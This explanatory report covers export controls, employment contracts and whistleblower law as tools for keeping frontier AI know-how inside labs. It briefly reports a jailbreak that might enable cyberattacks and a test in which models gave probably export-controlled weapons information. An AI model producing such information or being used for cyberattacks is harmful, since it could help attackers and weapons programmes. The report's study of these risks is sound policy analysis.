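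However, deemed-export rules do not cover everything on the list. BIS exempted deemed exports from the licence requirement in its 2022 controls on advanced AI chips, so US chip companies did not need a licence under those controls to share the covered technology with their Chinese engineers. Older entries for semiconductor technology still applied. A company therefore has to find out which control covers a design before deciding whether a foreign engineer may see it.

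### What falls outside

The regulations do not cover published information, which means information the public can get without restrictions on sharing it, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

A frontier lab that keeps its methods secret can't use the research exemption, but this matters little because most AI methods aren't on the control list.

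Export controls also do not cover a person's general skill. An engineer who is good at finding faults in large clusters can take a job abroad without exporting anything, unless they pass on controlled information there. A government that wants to restrict the work itself needs an activity control, which requires a licence for what a person does.

### A chip design, a file of weights and a remembered recipe

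Export controls clearly cover a complete design for an advanced AI chip. The chip is on the control list, a companion entry covers the technology to develop and produce it, and much of the design is peculiarly responsible for the chip's performance. Sending the design file to a Chinese company requires a licence, as does reading its contents to the company over the telephone.

Model weights are not currently on the control list. A lab can send its weights to most countries without a licence, although it still needs one for many organisations on the Entity List and for certain military uses. The regulations do not apply to published weights.

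The third case is a researcher who remembers a training recipe, say the order of four training stages and the mix of data in each, and describes it to a foreign lab. The description counts as technology even though it is spoken. But it is not required for any listed item, because it does not help anyone make a chip and the trained model it helps to make is not on the list. The researcher needs a licence only if the recipient or the intended use triggers one, and the conversation leaves no customs record.

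The regulations protect chip designs well, although chip makers guard those closely anyway, but they barely cover the methods used to train AI models. A lab worried about its secrets would want roughly the reverse.

### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

For a time, the list had an entry for model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited chip exports to most of the world and added entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and required a licence worldwide, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

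An H100 chip running at about 40 percent of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so about 30,000 of them would need three months to reach 10^26 operations. Only a handful of companies could have trained a model with that much computation when BIS wrote the rule.

The entry left out open weights for the practical reason that nobody can contain a file once it is public (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It also covered weights but not the methods for producing them, so the researcher who remembers the recipe would probably not have needed a licence even if BIS had enforced the entry.

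BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies had to decide for themselves how much legal risk to take, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the change was legally a "rule".

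The formal repeal came with the rule of 19 November 2026, which removed entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists other provisions the rule removed, including the definition of "model weights" and the extension of the control to some weights produced abroad. Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomes the repeal as the end of an attempt at central planning. Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under the entry, so its history provides no evidence on whether a weight control slows foreign developers or burdens US ones.

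### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Between the decision not to enforce the rule and its repeal, the government briefly imposed a much broader licence requirement on one company. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Under the letter, providing access over the internet counted as a transfer, and the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

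The trigger was a security problem. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to identify their users.

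Two weeks later, the government relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that talks with the company had made "significant progress" and mentioned its commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

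On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export, "including deemed export". Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement that it would begin restoring access the next day.

The letter shows how quickly the government can act when it uses an existing power against a single company. Because the control depended on nationality and the company had no system for checking it, a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer for more than two weeks. The control also restricted the work of Anthropic's foreign researchers, who could not legally use models that some of them may have helped to build.

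### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown concedes that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but calls the rest of the legal reasoning novel.

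The main difficulty is that a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and only the customer's questions and the model's answers cross the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of software is not an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that position applies only if the user can't download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology.

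Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026 that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power. The bill suggests that BIS lacks the power but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The three advisory opinions are better evidence, since they give BIS's own reading of its rules and are still on its website.

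To count as technology, the models would also have to be information for developing, producing or using some item, and the letter named none. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, when it could not have meant a model like Fable 5. The worldwide scope is also hard to defend, because it uses a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for a Canadian office worker.

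The procedure may be another weak point. The Act's section on emerging technologies sets up an interagency process to identify them and ties interim controls to technologies that have been through it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order had not had an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A court might find that a review was required, at least for the first of the two grounds.

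One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion is a US company with employees in Canada, and it had built its litigation software on Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion had to make an argument of this kind because the Act exempts export decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

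Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government has a strong argument that the judge has nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could repeat its action. No ruling in the case is known, so it remains unsettled whether access is an export.

BIS's November 2026 rule takes a more conventional approach to remote access. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to claim that renting out computing power is itself an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the older position on cloud services but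 does not fully overturn it.

That approach does not help with a model hosted in the United States, because no chip leaves the country. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use the control list's temporary category for items it has not yet classified, and publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. This would still not settle whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, but Congress could do so by passing the pending bill or one like it.

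### Model outputs as controlled technology

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an AI model's answer can itself be controlled technology. The legal definitions depend on what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a machine produced it. A missile guidance schematic, for example, is just as dangerous when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a leaked document.

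The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the arms regulations to test whether AI models produce controlled information. It asked models from four leading US developers direct questions, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show how useful they would be to a weapons programme.

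Published information is exempt from export controls, and this exemption will often cover a model's answers because models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication. Just Security concludes that the company offering the model is probably the exporter. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

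Complying would be very hard. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, but a model has to answer in seconds. The rules also depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which a model usually can't verify. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Refusing all questions on controlled subjects would rule out large parts of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing, while Chinese developers would face no such limits.

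Just Security therefore recommends that the agencies focus on the most sensitive fields and consider what foreign models can already do. Neither agency had issued guidance when the article was written. Just Security also recommends technology control plans for labs, because their foreign employees may use unreleased models that lack the usual safeguards.

The argument would cover only some AI know-how. A model that helped a Chinese engineer design a faster AI chip could release listed technology. If it helped the same engineer fix a failing training job, it would normally release nothing on the list, for the same reason that the remembered recipe falls outside the list. The argument is also narrower than the June letter, because it would make a developer responsible for particular answers, while the letter covered every use of the two models, including correcting the spelling in an e-mail.

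### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried before to control software whose principles were widely known. In the early 1990s, the arms regulations covered encryption software, and companies generally had to limit keys to 40 bits if they wanted to export it easily. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and a determined attacker could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys allowed within the US were 2^88 times harder to break this way.

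The controls worked badly against code that anyone could copy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people abroad could buy and scan. In another case, the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but classed a disk containing the book's code as a munition.

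The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence, and in 1993 that the paper needed one too. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

In 1996, a federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the State Department's licensing scheme for encryption exports was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and in 1997 the court reached the same conclusion about those rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that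 officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

People often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech, but the panel's opinion lost its force as precedent when the full appeals court decided later in 1999 to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified it first, and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

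For AI, the precedent is most useful to researchers who want to publish. A training recipe written in plain English is more obviously speech than a computer program, and a rule requiring its author to seek a licence before publishing would face all of Bernstein's objections. Weights are a harder case because a file of billions of numbers conveys little to a human reader. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections. The June letter set no public criteria for granting a licence, so it would have fared poorly by that standard.

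In practice, the comparison with encryption is less favourable to openness. Encryption ran on any home computer, and foreign companies were already selling it, so US controls mostly cost US firms sales. A frontier model needs a large computing cluster, and its weights can stay secret if the lab protects them. The encryption controls failed mainly because the code was already public, as the weights of open-weight models are. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

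*Bernstein* also does not protect a researcher who sells an employer's secret method to a foreign company. Bernstein wanted to publish his work, and courts have been much more willing to let the government punish private transfers of controlled technical data, as Roth's conviction shows. The obstacle to prosecuting such a sale under export law is that most AI methods are not on the control list.

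## Writing employment contracts that limit what leavers can pass on

An employment contract can protect a training recipe that is not on any export control list, because an employer and an employee can agree to keep almost any unpublished information secret. Employees can take know-how with them in several ways, so an employer usually needs more than one clause. National law determines which clauses a court will enforce, and it varies most on non-competes.

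### Confidentiality and ownership of inventions

A confidentiality agreement usually restricts what an employee may disclose or use during the job and afterwards. It suits written records and algorithmic secrets because a drafter can describe them. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise AI companies to define clearly what is confidential. A clause covering "unpublished results of experiments on the mixture of training data" is easier to obey than one covering "all information about the company's business". The broader clause includes the office floor plan as well as the training recipe, and leaves an engineer unsure what to say in a job interview.

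Confidentiality agreements work poorly for tacit knowledge. Copying a file leaves traces in access logs, but a conversation usually leaves none. Suppose a leaver knows that a promising method failed in a full-size model, and says "I wouldn't bother" when new colleagues propose trying it. That remark uses the former employer's information, but the former employer will almost certainly never hear of it. Even the leaver may not know whether the advice came from a secret result or from general judgement. A narrow agreement restricts the worker little, but a broad one may prevent a researcher from describing years of their own work to the next employer.

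An invention assignment makes the employer the owner of what an employee invents in the job. It stops a leaver from patenting a method or founding a company on it, and it helps settle who owns the method if the employer later sues. It does not stop anyone from talking about the method. It covers identifiable code and ideas, but not skill. An employer usually notices a breach when the leaver applies for a patent, publishes a paper or launches a product. The worker gives up side projects that overlap with the job. Some contracts also claim inventions from a period after the job ends, which can deter the next employer from hiring the worker.

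### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete bars a person from working for rivals for a set time, so it covers tacit knowledge too, and the employer does not have to prove that anyone disclosed anything. Breaches are fairly easy to notice because researchers announce new jobs and put their names on papers, although informal advice to a rival may go unnoticed. Non-competes are hard on workers. An unpaid one can mean months without income from the work the person is trained for, and even a paid one takes a researcher out of a field that changes quickly.

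With garden leave, a worker who gives notice stays employed and paid but does no work until the notice period ends. Anyone who joins a rival in that time breaks a current contract, and the employer would notice in the same ways. The leaver's knowledge also goes out of date, because colleagues no longer share new results. The employer pays the salary, while the worker loses time and perhaps bonuses or shares, depending on how the contract treats the notice period. A leaver can still talk to friends at a rival lab during the leave, so the employer also needs a confidentiality agreement.

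### Recruiting colleagues, deferred pay and exit certification

A non-solicitation clause bars a leaver from recruiting former colleagues, usually for a limited period. It protects know-how that a team holds jointly, such as who understands which part of a training run. A rival that hires six members of a team may get a working group. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that two other researchers on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, soon followed John Jumper to Anthropic. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left to found a start-up.

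Nolan does not suggest that any of them broke a contract, and such moves show why a breach is hard to prove. A leaver may have recruited the colleagues who follow, or those colleagues may have had the same complaints and received similar offers. The clause places little burden on the leaver, but the colleagues may miss offers they would have liked.

An employer can also hold back part of a worker's pay, usually in shares, and cancel it if the worker joins a rival. The worker is still free to leave. Like a non-compete, such a term covers everything the worker knows. It is easy to apply because the employer already holds the pay and only has to find out where the worker has gone.

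Ordinary vesting, in which staff earn shares in instalments over several years, is less precise because someone who leaves early loses the remaining instalments whether or not they join a rival. Goodwin's *Why The AI Race Hinges On Elite Talent* (2025) describes longer vesting periods, payments tied to performance, and "revesting", which restarts the schedule for key people. But a rich rival can make up for a researcher's $2 million loss by offering $2 million more, and Nolan compares salaries in this market to those of professional athletes.

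An exit certification is a statement, sometimes sworn, that the leaver has returned all devices and kept no documents. It covers only recorded know-how and adds little to what the confidentiality agreement already forbids. It is mainly useful as evidence. If the logs later show a large download in the leaver's last week, a false certificate makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Counihan and colleagues recommend checking the logs and recovering devices at the same time. They also recommend watching valuable staff more closely when those staff sell shares or interview elsewhere, which places many people who will never take anything under suspicion.

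Signing an honest certificate places almost no burden on the worker, as long as the employer does not add new promises to the exit paperwork. The next employer can ask for a similar statement that the worker has brought no confidential material.

### What frontier labs have done

London-based Google DeepMind is the best-documented example of a frontier lab that makes leavers wait before joining a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that it was enforcing non-competes of six to 12 months against some AI researchers in the UK. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) adds that the terms especially affected people working on key projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers had a full year of paid garden leave. Google defended its terms as standard. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, advised others not to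 sign such contracts, though Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* notes that people who need a steady income may have little choice.

These terms have not stopped DeepMind's staff from joining its competitors. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 AI researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The figures cover DeepMind worldwide and do not show how long anyone waited between jobs, so the clauses may have delayed some of these moves.

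Zeki's researchers also suggest that DeepMind's tighter publication rules made it less attractive to people who care about research. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. If the publication rules did contribute, a measure meant to keep methods inside the company also encouraged people who knew those methods to leave.

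At other labs, the public evidence is mostly about shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that staff at many leading labs receive much of their pay in shares that they can't freely sell. They often depend on sales that the company organises, so the company can pressure them to sign restrictive agreements even after they have earned the shares.

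### What a year of garden leave buys

Suppose a secret's value halves every h months, as rivals discover it themselves or move on to something better. After t months of garden leave, the fraction of its value that remains is 2^(−t/h). After a year of leave, a quarter of the value remains if it halves every six months, and half remains if it halves every year.

To compare this with the salary cost, the example below assumes that:

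- 50 people leave for rivals, and each serves a year of garden leave;
- each earns $377,611 a year, the top of the range that Windows Central gives for an average AI software engineer at Microsoft;
- each would otherwise pass on everything immediately, and passes on nothing until the leave ends;
- no two of them know the same secrets.

The salaries come to about $18.9 million. If the secrets lose three-quarters of their value during the year, the leave pays for itself when the employer would lose at least $377,611 ÷ 0.75, or about $503,000, per leaver if a rival had that person's knowledge on the first day.

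| | Value halves every six months | Value halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| Left after six months | 50% | 71% |
| Left after a year | 25% | 50% |
| Salary cost of a year's leave for 50 people | $18.9 million | $18.9 million |
| Value per leaver at which a year's leave breaks even | $503,000 | $755,000 |

Garden leave therefore works best for secrets that lose value quickly, and the first months help most. If a secret's value halves every six months, the first six months of leave cost $9.4 million, and the secret loses half its value in that time. Another six months cost the same, but the secret loses only a further quarter of its original value.

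An employer should stop paying a leaver when another month's salary would cost more than the value the secret would lose in that month. If the leaver's knowledge is worth $500,000 and its value halves every six months, that point comes after about five months. If the value halves every year, even the first month's salary costs more than the value lost.

Senior researchers at frontier labs can earn far more than the assumed salary. At $2 million each, the year would cost $100 million, and each person's knowledge would have to be worth $2.7 million or $4 million to justify the cost, depending on how fast it becomes outdated.

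The assumption that no two people know the same secrets matters even more. If all 50 know the same training method, a rival needs only one of them, so a single exemption or careless conversation could waste most of the money. Tacit knowledge also becomes outdated more slowly than the formula assumes. An engineer who can find the fault in a stalled training job can probably still do so after a year at home. The calculation also ignores society's loss of 50 years of skilled work, some of which might have gone into making AI safer.

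### Clauses aimed at foreign governments

A company's non-compete may do little for a state that wants to keep know-how from a particular country. It might bar a researcher from joining Meta or OpenAI for a year but allow a job at a foreign military university, which is not a competitor because it sells no AI models. It could even make the foreign job more attractive, because the researcher could start at once. TechRepublic reports that critics of DeepMind's terms similarly worry that the terms may push researchers abroad.

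The company also decides whether to enforce the clause. It may lose interest in doing so once a method is commercially out of date, although the method could still help a military programme that is years behind. Damages may not deter someone who has moved abroad and now works for a government willing to pay the damages on their behalf.

A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure to any outsider, so it already covers foreign governments. A clause aimed at those governments would have to restrict work as well as disclosure. It might read: "For two years after last having access to restricted training information, the employee will not work for, advise or train any organisation that the employee knows, or has good reason to believe, a listed government controls or directs, on the development of large AI models."

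The clause includes "advise or train" because experts can pass on tacit knowledge without taking a job. "Controls or directs" covers a government that acts through a company or a university. Wider wording, such as "receives money from", would also cover much ordinary academic research. The two years run from the person's last access to the information, so someone who moved to unrelated work long before leaving is not restricted. The list of governments should be public, and the contract should state whether later additions apply to people who have already left.

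Whether the clause restricts a move should depend on the new employer, and the clause should cover all staff with the same access, whatever their nationality. A clause covering only Chinese employees would invite discrimination claims and miss everyone else a foreign government might recruit. Even a neutral clause most affects researchers from listed countries, who may be unable to go home and continue in their field. To limit the harm, the contract could let a leaver ask for permission and require an answer within 30 days.

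The contract would also need to specify who can enforce the clause. It could require the company to report suspected breaches and to get the government's consent before waiving the clause, or it could give the government its own right to sue where the law allows. But a contract cannot create a criminal offence, so a state that wants prison sentences as a deterrent needs a statute.

### Non-disparagement and the freedom to warn

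Secrecy clauses must leave staff free to report dangers. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The non-disparagement terms would have indefinitely barred them from criticising OpenAI, even when the criticism relied entirely on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million in equity at risk. OpenAI apologised after press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms.

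A non-disparagement clause protects almost no know-how. A former employee's criticism of management doesn't help a competitor train a better model, and a confidentiality agreement already covers the training recipe. An employer that only wants to protect its methods can therefore leave the clause out.

Promising not to enforce a bad clause is a weaker remedy than removing it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they could not be enforced, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Under Rule 21F-17, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the Commission, whether or not the agreement has silenced anyone. One case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

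Existing law gives AI workers less protection when the danger they see doesn't involve a legal violation. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of legal violations. The state's newer AI law, SB 53, also covers warnings of catastrophic risk, but only above a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people in the company with authority to act. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker, provide double back pay and cover legal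 costs. Workers could not waive these rights by contract.

The bill would also help to protect know-how, because it covers reports of security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. It would protect an engineer who told a regulator that the lab stored its training methods carelessly. Bullock and Arnold approve of protecting reports about dangers only when they go to officials or people inside the company, because a broader law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. However, this limit leaves workers unprotected if they go to the press after officials ignore them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

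They identify several other gaps. The bill does not explicitly protect unvested shares or a worker's visa status, and it leaves out employees of independent organisations that test a lab's models. The words "failure to appropriately respond" might also let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The bill would stop an employer from enforcing a secrecy clause against a whistleblower but not from writing one, so they recommend a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17.

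Congress had not passed the bill by September 2026. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for it, described it in January as stalled in committee, and Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* lists both the Senate and House versions as pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill in July, but a Senate vote of 50 to 46 was not enough to bring the Senate's version to the floor. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, noted in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the Senate committee's text. An amendment still waiting for a floor vote could then be left out.

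Employers can put similar protections into their contracts without waiting for Congress. Next to the duty of secrecy, a contract can list the agencies to which employees may report a danger without asking or telling the company. It can let them include enough technical detail for an official to check the warning, and state that they will keep their earned shares if they make such a report.

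## Whether those contracts can be enforced, and what they change

Suppose an engineer who plans large training jobs at a frontier lab resigns on Friday and wants to start at a competitor on Monday. She earns $400,000 a year, and her contract includes a confidentiality clause and a 12-month non-compete. Courts in California, Florida, England and China would generally enforce a well-drafted confidentiality clause, but they would differ widely in how they treat the non-compete.

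### California

In California, a non-compete would not stop an employee from joining a competitor immediately. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. The rule dates from 1872. An amendment in force since 2024, reproduced in Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 16600* (2024), requires courts to read the section broadly, so even a short and narrow non-compete is void.

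Section 16600.5, also new in 2024, extends the ban to contracts signed elsewhere. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void clause is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer who tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the engineer could sue. The legal-technology company Vaquill (2026) read the official text on 6 October 2026 and found both sections in force. It also lists a newer section, 16608, on "stay-or-pay" terms, which require workers to repay money if they leave.

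OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so its law matters most for frontier labs. California law would probably also void the clause suggested earlier, which bars work for listed foreign governments, because section 16600 has no exception for national security. California labs therefore depend on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law.

### Florida and the failed federal ban

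A Florida court would probably order the engineer not to take the job. The state's CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, allows non-competes of up to four years. Jimerson Birr's *How Florida’s CHOICE Act Reshaped Non-Compete Enforcement* (2026) explains that the Act did not replace Florida's older statute, which still applies to agreements that don't meet the Act's definitions.

The Act covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. In Palm Beach County that threshold was about $150,000 in 2023, according to the National Law Review, so most frontier engineers would qualify. According to DLA Piper's *Florida CHOICE Act expanding employer non-compete options takes effect*, the employer must also follow certain formalities, such as giving the engineer the agreement at least seven days before the job offer expires and telling her in writing that she may consult a lawyer.

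If the employer has done this, the court must issue a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. Barnes & Thornburg's *Florida expands noncompete enforceability* explains that the engineer can avoid the injunction only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the agreement is invalid or that the employer does not need it to protect against unfair competition. That is higher than the usual civil standard, under which a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The injunction can also stop the new employer from hiring her, according to Morrison Foerster's *Florida Doubles Down on Non-Competes as Florida CHOICE Act Becomes Law*.

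An employer that uses garden leave under the Act must keep paying base salary, but the Act requires no pay during a non-compete. Four years is also much longer than most AI secrets stay valuable. If a secret's value halves every six months, less than half a percent of that value is left after four years.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to replace these differing state laws with a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide, but a federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect. In September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that the rule would have cancelled thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026) reports that the commission formally withdrew the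 rule on 12 February 2026. The commission now challenges employers' non-competes case by case.

Congress could still change the law. In September 2026 a House Democrat and a House Republican reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act, which would limit non-competes "except in certain cases" (Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026)).

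### England

An English court treats a non-compete as void unless the employer shows that the clause protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Trade secrets are a legitimate interest, but an employee's general skill is not, even if she acquired it on the job. The court considers what was reasonable when the parties signed, so a clause may fail against a senior researcher who signed it years earlier as a junior assistant with no access to secrets.

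Judges can delete words from an excessive clause if what remains makes sense and the contract's overall effect does not change much. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court removed two words that would have stopped a recruiter from owning even a few shares in a competitor, and upheld the rest of her six-month non-compete. But a court will not shorten a 12-month clause to six months. If a lab's own evidence suggests that its methods are out of date within six months, the engineer has a good argument that her 12-month clause is too long, and the whole clause could then be unenforceable.

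The government is considering changes. In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) invited comments. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* summarises the options:

- a legal limit on length, for all employers or according to company size;
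- a complete ban;
- a ban below a certain salary;
- a ban below a certain salary, with a three-month limit above it.

One suggested salary threshold for a ban on non-competes is £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). A ban below that level would not affect most senior AI researchers' contracts. A three-month limit on non-competes would affect Google DeepMind, which has used non-competes of six to 12 months in the UK. If a secret's value halves every six months, 71 percent of it would remain when a three-month non-compete ended.

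None of these options is law, and earlier attempts at reform failed. Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review* says that the previous government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate before the 2024 election. *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) records that the department called its new paper a basis for discussion, not a formal consultation.

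### China

Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years, but the employer has to pay for them. If the contract does not specify an amount, the default is 30 percent of the employee's average monthly salary over the previous year, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. If the former employer fails to pay for three months, the employee can end the non-compete (Shanghai government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025)).

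In September 2025 the labour ministry issued guidelines saying employers should generally pay at least 30 percent of an employee's former salary, even if the contract sets a lower figure, and at least 50 percent for restraints of more than a year. L&E Global (2025) adds that employers must identify the trade secrets at stake and may not impose non-competes on staff arbitrarily. Freshfields notes that the guidelines are not technically binding. But courts have also objected to very low payments. China Briefing's *Non-Compete Agreements in China* describes a Shanghai case in which the employer paid only the minimum wage, 5.8 percent of the employee's former salary, and the court ordered it to pay 30 percent.

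A non-compete is invalid unless the employee had access to trade secrets or related confidential information, which the employer must prove. This rule responds to widespread overuse of non-competes. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Abuse of Non-Compete Clauses is Killing Their Economy* cites a Wuhan University study of 545 court rulings, of which only 21 percent concerned senior managers. It also mentions a security guard whose former employer sued him for 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for taking a guard's job at another firm.

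The engineer in the example clearly had access to secrets, so a Chinese court would probably enforce her 12-month clause if the lab paid her at least $120,000. A two-year restraint at 50 percent would cost the lab $400,000. Because the employer has to pay, it has a reason to restrain only people whose knowledge is worth the money.

| Where | A 12-month non-compete | Longest term | Pay required |
|---|---|---|---|
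| California | Void | None allowed | Not applicable |
| Florida, under the CHOICE Act | Enforceable unless the engineer has clear and convincing evidence against it | Four years | None |
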